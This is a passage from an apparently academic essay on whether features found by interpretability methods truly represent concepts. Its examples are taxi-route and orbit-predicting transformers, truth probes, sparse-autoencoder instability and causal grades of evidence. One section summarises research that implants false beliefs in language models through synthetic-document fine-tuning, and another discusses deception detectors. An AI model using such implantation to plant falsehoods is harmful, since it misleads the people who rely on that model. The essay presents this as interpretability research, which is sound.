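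The model also used these features. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the feature for the taxi's current intersection and added the feature for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from that intersection. Features for random intersections had this effect in only 8%.

The routes implied a strange map because the features for different intersections overlap. There are thousands of these features, but 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variance. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and noise grows, so the feature for a different intersection can become the most active. Such situations make up about 0.1% of the states in the training data but 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. Their control had ruled out errors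 scattered evenly over the routes, but not errors with a shared cause.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the model's illegal moves by what had happened inside the model. In 25% of cases, the most active feature was for a wrong intersection, and the model's move would often have been legal there. Removing the noise in the position signal reduced the probability of an illegal move by about 80%. This is misrepresentation in Harding's sense, because the later layers process the ride as though the taxi were somewhere else. In another 24%, the feature for the true intersection was still the strongest, but several wrong ones together raised the score of an illegal move. In these cases, it is hard to say that the model had the wrong position. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the strongest competing feature had almost nothing in common with the true one. This is closer to losing the representation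 than to having a false one.

Adding the odd circumstances to the feature's label, so that none of these cases counts as a mistake, brings back the disjunction problem. Harding mentions a more principled reason to doubt that they are mistakes. Some defenders of teleosemantics deny that a state misrepresents when the inputs have shifted and the network is working as training shaped it to. On their view, the position features may be outside the conditions in which they have a function.

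Slips don't explain all the failures. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of rides with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the errors. On detours, it raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%, which removed only about a quarter of the failures.

By contrast, in the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues' method could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. This is a stricter count than a probe's average accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the earlier 91%, but the features that exist are much worse. Both models did have a "goal compass", a circular arrangement of states that encodes the direction of the destination, and changing it changed where the taxi went. These models seem to have no usable representation of most intersections and to rely instead on an approximately correct representation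 of the destination's direction.

### Orbits without forces

A network can also predict the world very accurately using states that represent something other than what a scientist hoped to find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well by treating them as ellipses, without knowing about the force that produces them. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had learned about that force, as Newton had.

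They tested this by checking what the model learned easily. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. Suppose that φ(x) is the true state of the world after a sequence x, and f is the function that the model learns from a small set of new examples D. In the simplest case, where f has two possible outputs, a model that learns in terms of the true state should score high on both

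respecting state = P(f(x) = f(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))
distinguishing state = 1 − P(f(x) = f(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

with the probabilities taken over many random choices of D. For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the researchers used a continuous version of the test. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

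The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true state. The strange formulas are the search's best fits to bad answers, so they are not evidence that the transformer contains five laws of gravity.

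Before fine-tuning, the model failed to represent force rather than misrepresenting it. Nobody had found an internal state whose job was to stand for force, and the model's task gave it no obvious need for one. After fine-tuning, the model's outputs did have that job, because the researchers had assigned it, and most of those outputs misrepresented force.

An apparent error in a feature may also mean that the network represents something else. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer with a long context learns a Keplerian model of orbits, based on the shape of the whole orbit, while one with a short context learns a Newtonian model, based on local forces. A transformer that can see most of an orbit has little need to compute the force. If its states encode the ellipse and a researcher labels them "force", the mistake is in the researcher's label.

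Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to Othello. Pre-training left the transformer's score for respecting the board state at about 0.70 and lowered its score for distinguishing states from 0.84 to 0.62. When they fine-tuned a pre-trained model to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right next moves. These results need not conflict with the interventions on Othello-GPT, where editing the model's internal representation of the board changed the predicted moves. The fine-tuning test concerns which information a network draws on when it learns something new, while the edits concern what it uses in the task it already knows. A network can also favor grouping positions by their legal moves and still have a detailed map. In the random-walk taxi model, intersections with the same legal moves have similar features, but researchers can still tell nearly all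 of them apart.

### Falsehoods implanted by training

Taxi slips are accidental, but researchers can also produce errors deliberately by training a language model on documents that present a falsehood as fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues applied this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, to Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not* (2025). For each false claim, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and similar texts, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when recipes usually call for 350°F.

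The researchers tested how far the result resembled belief. The model trained on the cake documents used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the false temperature affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance. Most implanted claims also survived an instruction to reason from first principles and a debate with a second model that argued against them. Claims that contradict basic science held up less well. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

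Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations for true and false answers to 200 ordinary questions. When they applied it to the implanted claims, it classed the implanted falsehood as true and the correct statement as false for most subjects. A single direction can therefore be systematically wrong about the world, and a researcher would still be correct to read it as "the model treats this as true".

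A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims that they had not implanted, and trained probes to pick out the falsehoods. They tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model internally represented the other claims as false, because the synthetic documents differ from ordinary text in ways that could leave a trace. They examined one of these probes and found that it relied partly on a feature for how normal a text is.

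Telling a model something in its prompt usually has a shallower effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to deepen it by fine-tuning one model on documents about false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. They then put new false claims in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the claim without mentioning the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after 10,000.

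To test whether the model answered as if the claims were true while still representing them as false, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers as the model answered. A false claim in the tag raised this measure well above its usual level in the original model, but in the trained model the measure was no higher for false claims than for true ones. However, the trained model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on a single falsehood. The lens can miss information that a model is using, so the absence of words for falsity is weaker evidence than a positive sign that the model represents the claim as true.

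Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model with rewards for acting on a claim without citing the tag, and acknowledged that this makes their behavioural scores harder to trust. Training on a single falsehood damages a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, so such a model may accept a false claim partly because it has become worse at rejecting claims in general.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an implanted belief is no easier to verify than any other, because researchers must still use the same methods. The model may be role-playing or may hold the claim only in some contexts. If the model uses the claim in distant inferences and maintains it when challenged, and a probe classifies it as true, misrepresentation is the best description. The case of the inverse-cube model is less clear, because which law it treats as true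 depends on how the question is asked.

### When a whole domain changes

Training a model on a false baking temperature leaves nearly everything else it has learned unchanged. One could alter a whole domain consistently instead. For example, one could rewrite every text so that Spain and Poland trade places, retrain a model that already has an internal map of Europe, and check where Madrid falls on that map. No published study appears to have done this with a real map, but several come close.

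*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses a world of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones, which are placed in "Atlantis". The names are random numbers, so only the training data connect a city with its coordinates. The data also treat the earth as flat. Early versions used a sphere, but the researchers decided that no geometry was canonical, because a model has to build its own from whatever data it receives. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) also uses placeholder names that carry no information about real places, so any geometry the model forms must come from the text.

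New text can conflict with a structure that the model already has. *ICLR* (2025) gave language models sequences of familiar words produced by a random walk on a graph, so that the order of the words had nothing to do with their meanings. With enough examples, the models' internal arrangement of the words changed suddenly to match the graph. For the days of the week, the new arrangement appeared but did not replace the old one.

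*Context Is King* (2026) found a stronger effect when the prompt stated the new relations. The stated rule determined whether a set of concepts formed a cycle or a branching tree, even when the next question had nothing to do with structure. When the rule conflicted with the stored arrangement, the model used the arrangement from the prompt, though it appeared in a clean form only in larger models. The effect was probably stronger because the model was given an explicit rule, rather than having to infer the graph from a random walk as in the other study.

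This evidence suggests that the geometry mostly follows the text, but that doesn't make the geometry false. If a prompt stipulates that Tuesday leads to both Thursday and Sunday, the resulting states match the stipulation but not the calendar. They are wrong only if they represent the calendar rather than the stipulation. The model would be treating the stipulated order as a fact about the calendar if it used that order to answer a later question about a real appointment, but not if it used the order only for questions about the prompt's made-up week.

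Retraining on a rewritten Europe raises the same issue, with less evidence to settle it, because the documents would be written as if they were about the real Spain. Gurnee and Tegmark's result for real places also needs careful interpretation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) predicted the coordinates of places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors learned from word co-occurrence. The R² was 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.91 for the largest Llama 2 model. Removing the directions associated with country names reduced accuracy the most, by about three times as much for latitude as removing those of comparable random words. A researcher who changed Spain's location in a few thousand documents but left these associations intact might therefore still be able to read the old map from the model, whether or not the model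 relied on it.

### What a direction for truth tracks

Some researchers look for a direction in a model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones on any subject, since such a direction might reveal when the model asserts something it treats as false. A probe that succeeds on simple statements could be tracking what is true, what the model treats as true, or what people commonly say. Most test statements don't distinguish these possibilities. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, a good model treats it as true, and it matches what people commonly say.

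Implanted falsehoods can help distinguish whether a probe tracks truth, common opinion or what the model believes. The probe used by Slocum and colleagues classified the false claim about cakes as true, so it was not tracking truth. Common opinion is harder to rule out, because 40,000 documents had just repeated the claim. But the probe also classified as true most false claims that the researchers had only put in a persuasive prompt, and appearing in a prompt does not make a claim common opinion. The model often abandoned those claims when challenged, so the probe seems to track what the model is treating as true for the moment, which may not be a settled belief. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites a related finding that adding a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies it as true.

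*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four standards for calling such a direction a belief. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where one would expect the model to know the answer. Coherence requires its classifications of related statements to be consistent. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, and use requires the representation to affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that, on many accounts, belief does not need an internal representation.

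Their criticism of existing probes is that accuracy and coherence leave too many candidates. A probe fitted to statements with known answers may have learned any property that those answers share, so its accuracy there does not guarantee that it will work elsewhere. Other methods avoid labels by searching for a direction whose verdicts are coherent. If P(s) is the probability that a probe gives to a statement s, it should satisfy

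P(s) + P(not s) = 1

Suppose P(s) + P(not s) = 1, and define Q(s) = 1 − P(s), which is high for whatever P rejects. Q passes the same test, because Q(s) + Q(not s) = 2 − 1 = 1. A further rule, that "s and t" is never more probable than s, would generally exclude Q. It would not exclude a direction that tracks what is true in a particular novel, or what a consistent person with false opinions would say. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures to be approximately coherent, even if researchers check a wider range of sentences, and they rely on two other criteria, accuracy and use, to exclude some of them.

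Researchers have tested uniformity more than any other standard, and their results conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks and found that most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Still, probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned, so a probe trained on one task was often useless on another.

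*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that general and domain-specific directions exist side by side. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well, so a probe trained on one domain may fail to transfer because it found a direction specific to that domain, not because there is no general one. Good transfer isn't conclusive either, since specific directions may exist even where a general probe works.

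Truth probes seem to work more uniformly across topics in better models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Llama-2-7B failed to generalise on all six topics, while larger and newer models gave better results and the choice of probe mattered less. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varied how many steps it takes to work out whether a statement is true, and a few steps were enough to degrade the probes considerably. A truth direction could therefore be reliable for facts the model has memorised but not for conclusions it has to compute.

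When a probe fails on new material, the fault may lie in the probe rather than the model. To tell which, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains and tests new probes on unfamiliar material and checks whether they can still separate true statements from false ones. It concludes that the model's representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar material. If so, part of what researchers call a truth direction reflects how familiar a statement looks, much like the feature for normal text among the implanted facts.

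Of the four standards, use is still the least tested in this work, because a probe only reads activations and doesn't test whether the model uses them. For most of these directions, the evidence supports at most the label "treated as true, in statements of this kind", so "true" is too strong a label.

### The four positions on these cases

| Case | Accuracy requirement | Structural view | Use view | Inferential view |
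|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk taxi model with the wrong intersection active | The label is false of this input; a looser version tolerates a rare misfire | The street map matches, but the match does not settle which point on it should be active | Misrepresents the position, since correcting the signal reduces illegal moves | The label supports conclusions about ordinary rides, not about long ones far from the goal |
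| Taxi models trained on shortest routes | "Direction of the goal" fits; labels for most intersections do not | Poor match with the streets, better match with compass directions | Represent the direction of the goal, and probably not most intersections | Support conclusions about heading, not location |
| Orbit model before fine-tuning | No feature has earned the label "force" | No known match with Newton's quantities; a match with ellipses is possible | Does not misrepresent force, because no state has that role | Supports conclusions about where planets will be, not about forces |
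| Plausible falsehood implanted by training | "True" is the wrong label; "treated as true" fits | The claim's place among true statements matches the documents, not the world | Misrepresents the world if the state guides the model's answers | Supports predictions about the model's answers, not about cakes |
| Days of the week rearranged in a prompt | The label must name the prompt's arrangement | Matches the prompt and not the calendar | Represents the arrangement that the model is using | Supports conclusions about this conversation only |
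| Direction for truth | "True" fails wherever the model is mistaken | Needs the same separation of true from false across subjects | Needs evidence that the model relies on the direction | Holds for the kinds of statement on which researchers have checked it |

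## Which of several fitting concepts a feature carries

Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force have the same form:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r² and F = k · q₁q₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are masses, q₁ and q₂ are the sizes of two charges, r is the distance between the bodies, and G and k are constants. A planet bound to a star moves in an ellipse, and in classical physics a light charge bound to a heavy charge of the opposite sign does too.

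Suppose a network learns to predict such paths from recorded positions, and researchers find a direction whose value follows this formula. Later layers use the direction, and editing it changes the predicted path in the right way. The match is then not trivial, but "gravitational pull" and "electrical attraction" both fit.

The two laws have different consequences in other situations. Like charges repel, while masses always attract. Doubling a planet's mass does not change its acceleration, because the force and the planet's resistance to it both double, but doubling the mass of a charged body halves its acceleration. A network trained on such cases might need to treat the two forces differently. If it has seen only the positions of bodies in orbit, nothing inside it ties its states to planets rather than charges. On the use view, the origin of the training data could decide which concept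 the direction carries, since success at predicting planets shaped it. An inferentialist could accept both an astronomer's reading of the direction as gravitational and an ion physicist's reading of it as electrical.

### Labels that agree on every test

Rival labels within a single domain can also make the same predictions only because of which examples researchers tested. Suppose a feature in a language model is active on "Paris", "Warsaw" and "Cairo" and inactive on "Lyon", "Kraków" and "Alexandria". It might stand for capitals, for each country's largest city, or for the city most often mentioned with the country. Each label predicts all six results, so each has a precision and recall of 1. Suppressing the feature might stop the model from naming Warsaw as Poland's capital, but that could also happen if the feature stands for largest cities and the model uses it to find capitals.

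Nigeria and Turkey are more useful test cases, because Lagos is larger than the capital, Abuja, and Istanbul is larger than Ankara. If the feature is active on "Lagos" and "Istanbul" and inactive on the two capitals, "capital" is the wrong label. "Largest city" and "most-mentioned city" would both still fit, since texts probably also mention Lagos and Istanbul more often than the capitals. Testing a hundred more countries like France, where one city fits all three labels, would not help choose between them.

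Researchers can fairly easily write inputs for a language model that fit one label but not another, such as a paragraph about an invented country whose capital is a village. A biologist would have more trouble finding an animal with a heart but no kidneys. But the model may process invented countries differently from real ones, so such a test works best alongside real examples.

Some concepts apply to exactly the same inputs. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no picture of a triangle can show which of these a feature stands for. Researchers could edit the earlier states that feed into the feature. If changing the states that represent side lengths affects the feature and changing those that represent angles does not, "equal sides" describes it better.

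### Words and things

"The city that texts mention most often" describes a pattern in language, while "capital" and "largest city" describe the world. Bender and Koller use a thought experiment, which Williams retells, to argue that a system with access only to text cannot connect it to the world. Two English speakers stranded on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. Its replies seem sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller conclude that it does not understand the messages. By the same reasoning, its internal states would represent signals rather than coconuts.

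A structuralist can reply that the octopus's states may be arranged in the same way as things on the island. Williams thinks this is not enough, because language is also arranged somewhat like the world. A model's states for colour words may match the colours only as a by-product of matching how people use the words. The word counts in the study by Abdou and colleagues make this a realistic possibility.

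Williams nevertheless thinks that a text-only model could represent the world. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still completed "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Initial training rewards only successful prediction, but the model could still use facts about the world to make its predictions. To continue a text by someone who knows little geography, it might first work out the real capital and then adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. The states it used in the first step would represent capitals, even though its task was only to predict text.

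Developers train many models further on people's ratings of their answers. Williams argues that this training favours true answers because they are true, which makes a model more likely to develop states that match the world. The argument is weaker where the raters are mistaken, because the training then favours what they believe. For example, raters who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw".

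Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations in two ways to find out which match it relies on. One adjustment would bring them closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals, and the other closer to pairs that are common in text, such as Australia and Sydney. The adjustment that improves performance more would indicate which match the model uses. For a model with only initial training, performance has to be measured by how well it predicts text. Chen and colleagues instead scored such models on whether their answers were correct in their experiment with cities, and did not test the match with text.

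If a model is trained on images as well as text, a feature may respond both to the word "coconut" and to photographs of coconuts, which is hard to explain by word statistics alone. But a photograph, like text, is a record of the world, so the feature could instead carry some pattern of pixels that photographs of coconuts share.

Acting through tools can make a bigger difference, because the model's success then depends partly on the world. Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model directs a robot. If someone reports a spilled drink, the system can break the request into steps such as finding a sponge. If training rewards such a system for fetching the sponge, states that match what people write about kitchens but not the kitchen the robot is in will lead to failures, and training will tend to correct those states. If developers connect a finished language model to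 a robot without further training, this correction hasn't happened, and an account based on training history assigns the model's states the same content as before. A web browser is an intermediate case, since most of what it returns is text.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even an explanation of a network's whole computation may leave more than one label that fits a part, and a toy network shows why. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). It has two neurons, h₁ = x + y and h₂ = max(0, x + y − 0.5), and its output is 3h₁ − 4h₂.

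| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If we count h₁ as "on" above 0.5 and h₂ as "on" above 1, then h₁ means "at least one" and h₂ means "both". The output is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. If we move the thresholds to 1.5 for h₁ and 0.25 for h₂, the labels swap, and the output is on when h₂ is on and h₁ is off. Both explanations fit every activation and every output.

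Swapping activations between runs distinguishes the original labels from the reversed ones. If we copy h₁ from a run in which one input is 1 into a run in which neither is, the output becomes 3, which we can count as on. The original labels correctly predict this and the result of every other swap, while the reversed labels predict that the output stays off here. Even so, "the number of inputs equal to 1" describes h₁ better than "at least one" or "both", and researchers who consider only yes-or-no labels would miss it.

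Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such alternatives in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave all the right answers when the rest was removed. They found 85 circuits and, on average, about 536 ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons. Then they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons on which interchange interventions gave the results each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

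When hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping of the kind that swaps test.

These counts probably overstate how many explanations truly compete. A network may compute the same value in two places, and then both locations are correct. A circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the intact network uses. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

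But many explanations remained, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the small final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They suggest accepting several explanations if each is useful for prediction or control. That is reasonable for some purposes, but explanations that predict the same behaviour can differ on what a particular neuron represents.

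### Dictionaries that change from run to run

The features that researchers label can vary with a sparse autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starts. They recommend treating the features as a useful decomposition of activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

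Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never, with the first group larger. This is compatible with the 30% figure, which comes from a different model and an autoencoder eight times as large.

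Removing the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to details of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Yet the unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often learned different axes within that region. Similarly, one can describe any point on a map by how far it lies north and east, or north-east and north-west. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, one autoencoder might find a feature for "weekend" and another a feature for "Friday and Saturday". Both labels could be accurate, and there may be nothing in the network that favours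 one over the other. In that case, the better reading describes the whole plane containing the circle.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how many it has available, as Leask and colleagues found in work cited by Gerasimov and colleagues. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. An autoencoder with only six features could recover those directions, and would represent a red triangle with one feature for red and one for triangle. An autoencoder with nine could give every combination its own feature. The standard sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations, favours the second solution because it is 2 when "red" and "triangle" are each active at 1, but only about 1.41 when a single "red triangle" feature represents both. "Red triangle" would then be an accurate label for the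 autoencoder's feature, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

### When two explanations are the same

Some explanations that seem to compete may be equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to estimate whether two networks work in the same way, without first having to describe how they work.

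They create variants of each network by altering components that are irrelevant to the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where similarity means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If p is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, the score is

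1 − |2p − 1|

If the networks work in the same way, each should be closer about half the time, for a score of 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, and two counted. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

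A high score does not show what either network represents, since a network trained on planets could get a perfect score against one trained on charges. The method also needs a way to identify irrelevant components, and Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found for the language models. If those circuits are not unique, the choice of variants is also uncertain.

### Tests that separate rival labels

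A test can distinguish between two labels only if they imply different results. Researchers therefore have to choose a test with specific competing labels in mind.

| Test | What it can separate | What it can leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs like those already tested | A label from one that happened to fit a small sample | "Capital" and "largest city", if they coincide in every new country |
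| Inputs on which the labels disagree | "Capital" and "largest city" | "Equal sides" and "equal angles" |
| Swapping a state between runs | "At least one" and "both" in the toy network | Labels that predict the same outputs after every swap |
| Editing the states that feed a feature | "Equal sides" and "equal angles" | "Gravitational pull" and "electrical attraction" |
| Adjusting activations towards the world or towards text | A match with real capitals and a match with common word pairs | The same two matches where the capital is also the usual pair |
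| Retraining the autoencoder | A recurring direction from one run's choice of axes | Any two labels for a recurring direction |
| Comparing two networks' activations | Networks with different algorithms | What the states in either network stand for |
| Checking where the training data came from | "Gravitational pull" and "electrical attraction" | Labels that are both true of all the training data |

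These tests compare labels that someone has already proposed. If none of the proposed concepts is right, they can at best eliminate them all.

### Doing the work of a concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks develop functional concept proxies, which are something less than concepts. A functional concept proxy is a state that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in some set T, but not in some task outside T. One of his examples comes from a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates images. When they switched off units that matched trees, trees disappeared from the images. In that task, the units did what a concept of a tree would do.

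The network also had units that produced meaningless vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that a person would never learn to connect beds with smudges, so a network that does has learned which pixels occur together rather than what a bed is. This argument isn't conclusive, since people also make irrelevant associations without losing the concepts. The definition of a proxy is still useful because it requires researchers to state the tasks for which a label holds.

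In another example, Chang and colleagues used a network to recognise simulated particle collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle. Physicists calculate such a particle's mass from more basic measurements. To test whether the network relied on mass, they weighted the data so that mass no longer helped to identify the particle. In one of their two physical models, the network then did no better than guessing. In the other, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which other particles scattered. The network had evidently been using mass, or something that served the same purpose. Boge thinks it lacked the concept of mass, because it almost certainly had no connected concepts of particles or decay. A cautious label would be "serves the same purpose as mass in classifying these collisions".

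A proxy need not correspond to any concept people have. Boge worries that a network may succeed by using a real pattern that nobody understands. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. In such a network, every familiar label might fit only some of the feature's behaviour.

### Networks that may not divide into features

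A more basic doubt is whether networks consist of features that each carry a concept. Researchers have found many directions that do, but the rest of the network may not work this way. A program that repeats a step may keep a counter, which has a clear role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a language model has a similar internal variable, the texts that activate it may have nothing informative in common. Other features may do different jobs in different contexts, so no single label is right for all of them.

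A network might also know something without having any state that represents it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess player who remembers a rule for how knights move still has to apply it. If applying a rule always required another remembered rule, the player could never move. At some point, the player must be disposed to move correctly without consulting a rule.

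The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. Some state must record which move it has chosen, but it may have chosen that move because the positions that followed were better on average. That reason depends on the whole search, so there may be no single state to label with it. Language models are not normally built with such a search, but their knowledge or aims could also be spread over many small dispositions.

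If a network does not divide into separate features, a larger autoencoder would not necessarily reveal any. This situation is also hard to distinguish from one in which the network has separate features but people have no concepts for them, because in both cases researchers would find directions that no label fits. A structure that clearly performs some function, but that nobody can describe as operations on separate directions, would be evidence that the network does not divide into separate features.

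## What predicting, steering, monitoring and learning from a model each require

Boge's proxies stand in for a concept in some of a network's tasks but not in others. People who interpret networks also have different tasks. Barez and colleagues give the aims of mechanistic interpretability as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour, and scientists who train networks on proteins or weather also hope to learn about those subjects. Part of the disagreement over what makes a reading right may come from these different aims. An engineer who wants a model to be more polite and an auditor who wants to know whether it is lying may both label a direction, but they need different things to be true of that direction.

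### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues grade claims about networks with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that h is a state inside a model and y is its response to a request, either refusing or complying. A claim of association says that

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

so that knowing the state changes the probability of a refusal. Researchers can establish this just by watching the model run. A claim of intervention says that

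p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

where "do" means that the researchers set the state to the value h̃ themselves. A counterfactual claim concerns a single occasion. The model complied with a particular request, and the claim is that it would have refused if h had been h̃.

Evidence that an internal state is associated with a behavior does not establish that changing the state would change the behavior. For example, an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both h and the refusal, in which case h predicts refusals even though changing h would not affect them.

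The difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is harder to see. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if layer 5 had held its values for the Colosseum. They argue that copying in those values cannot answer this without a model of what stays fixed. That seems too strict for a claim about activations, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. But the difficulty is real for claims about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused a request if it had considered it harmful, researchers must first decide which change in the activations counts as considering it harmful.

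Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims. A language model graded 186 claims from 50 papers, once for the method and once for the wording. In 53.5% of the claims that received a score, the wording had the higher grade. This figure depends on treating "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use the word loosely to mean "is decodable from". When Joshi and colleagues excused the claims that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%.

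The four uses of a reading rest on different claims.

| Use | Claim it rests on | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | The state goes with the behaviour wherever people will rely on the prediction | Association |
| Steering | Changing the state changes the behaviour as intended | Intervention |
| Monitoring | The state goes with deception, for example, in cases that nobody can check | Association that holds on unfamiliar data, and a counterfactual to explain a particular case |
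| Learning about the world | The state goes with something outside the network | Association or intervention in the world, as well as evidence about the network |

### Predicting and steering

Someone who only wants to forecast refusals can use any internal state that correlates with them, even if it doesn't cause them, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful request" actually responds to rude wording. It will still forecast refusals well if most rude requests are harmful and most polite ones are not, but the forecasts will get worse if people start making harmful requests politely.

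A false label therefore does little harm to forecasts while conditions stay the same. Under new conditions, the forecaster needs a reason to think that the association between the state and the behaviour will still hold, such as knowledge of how the state produces the behaviour. Forecasting what a model will do after someone edits it requires evidence from interventions.

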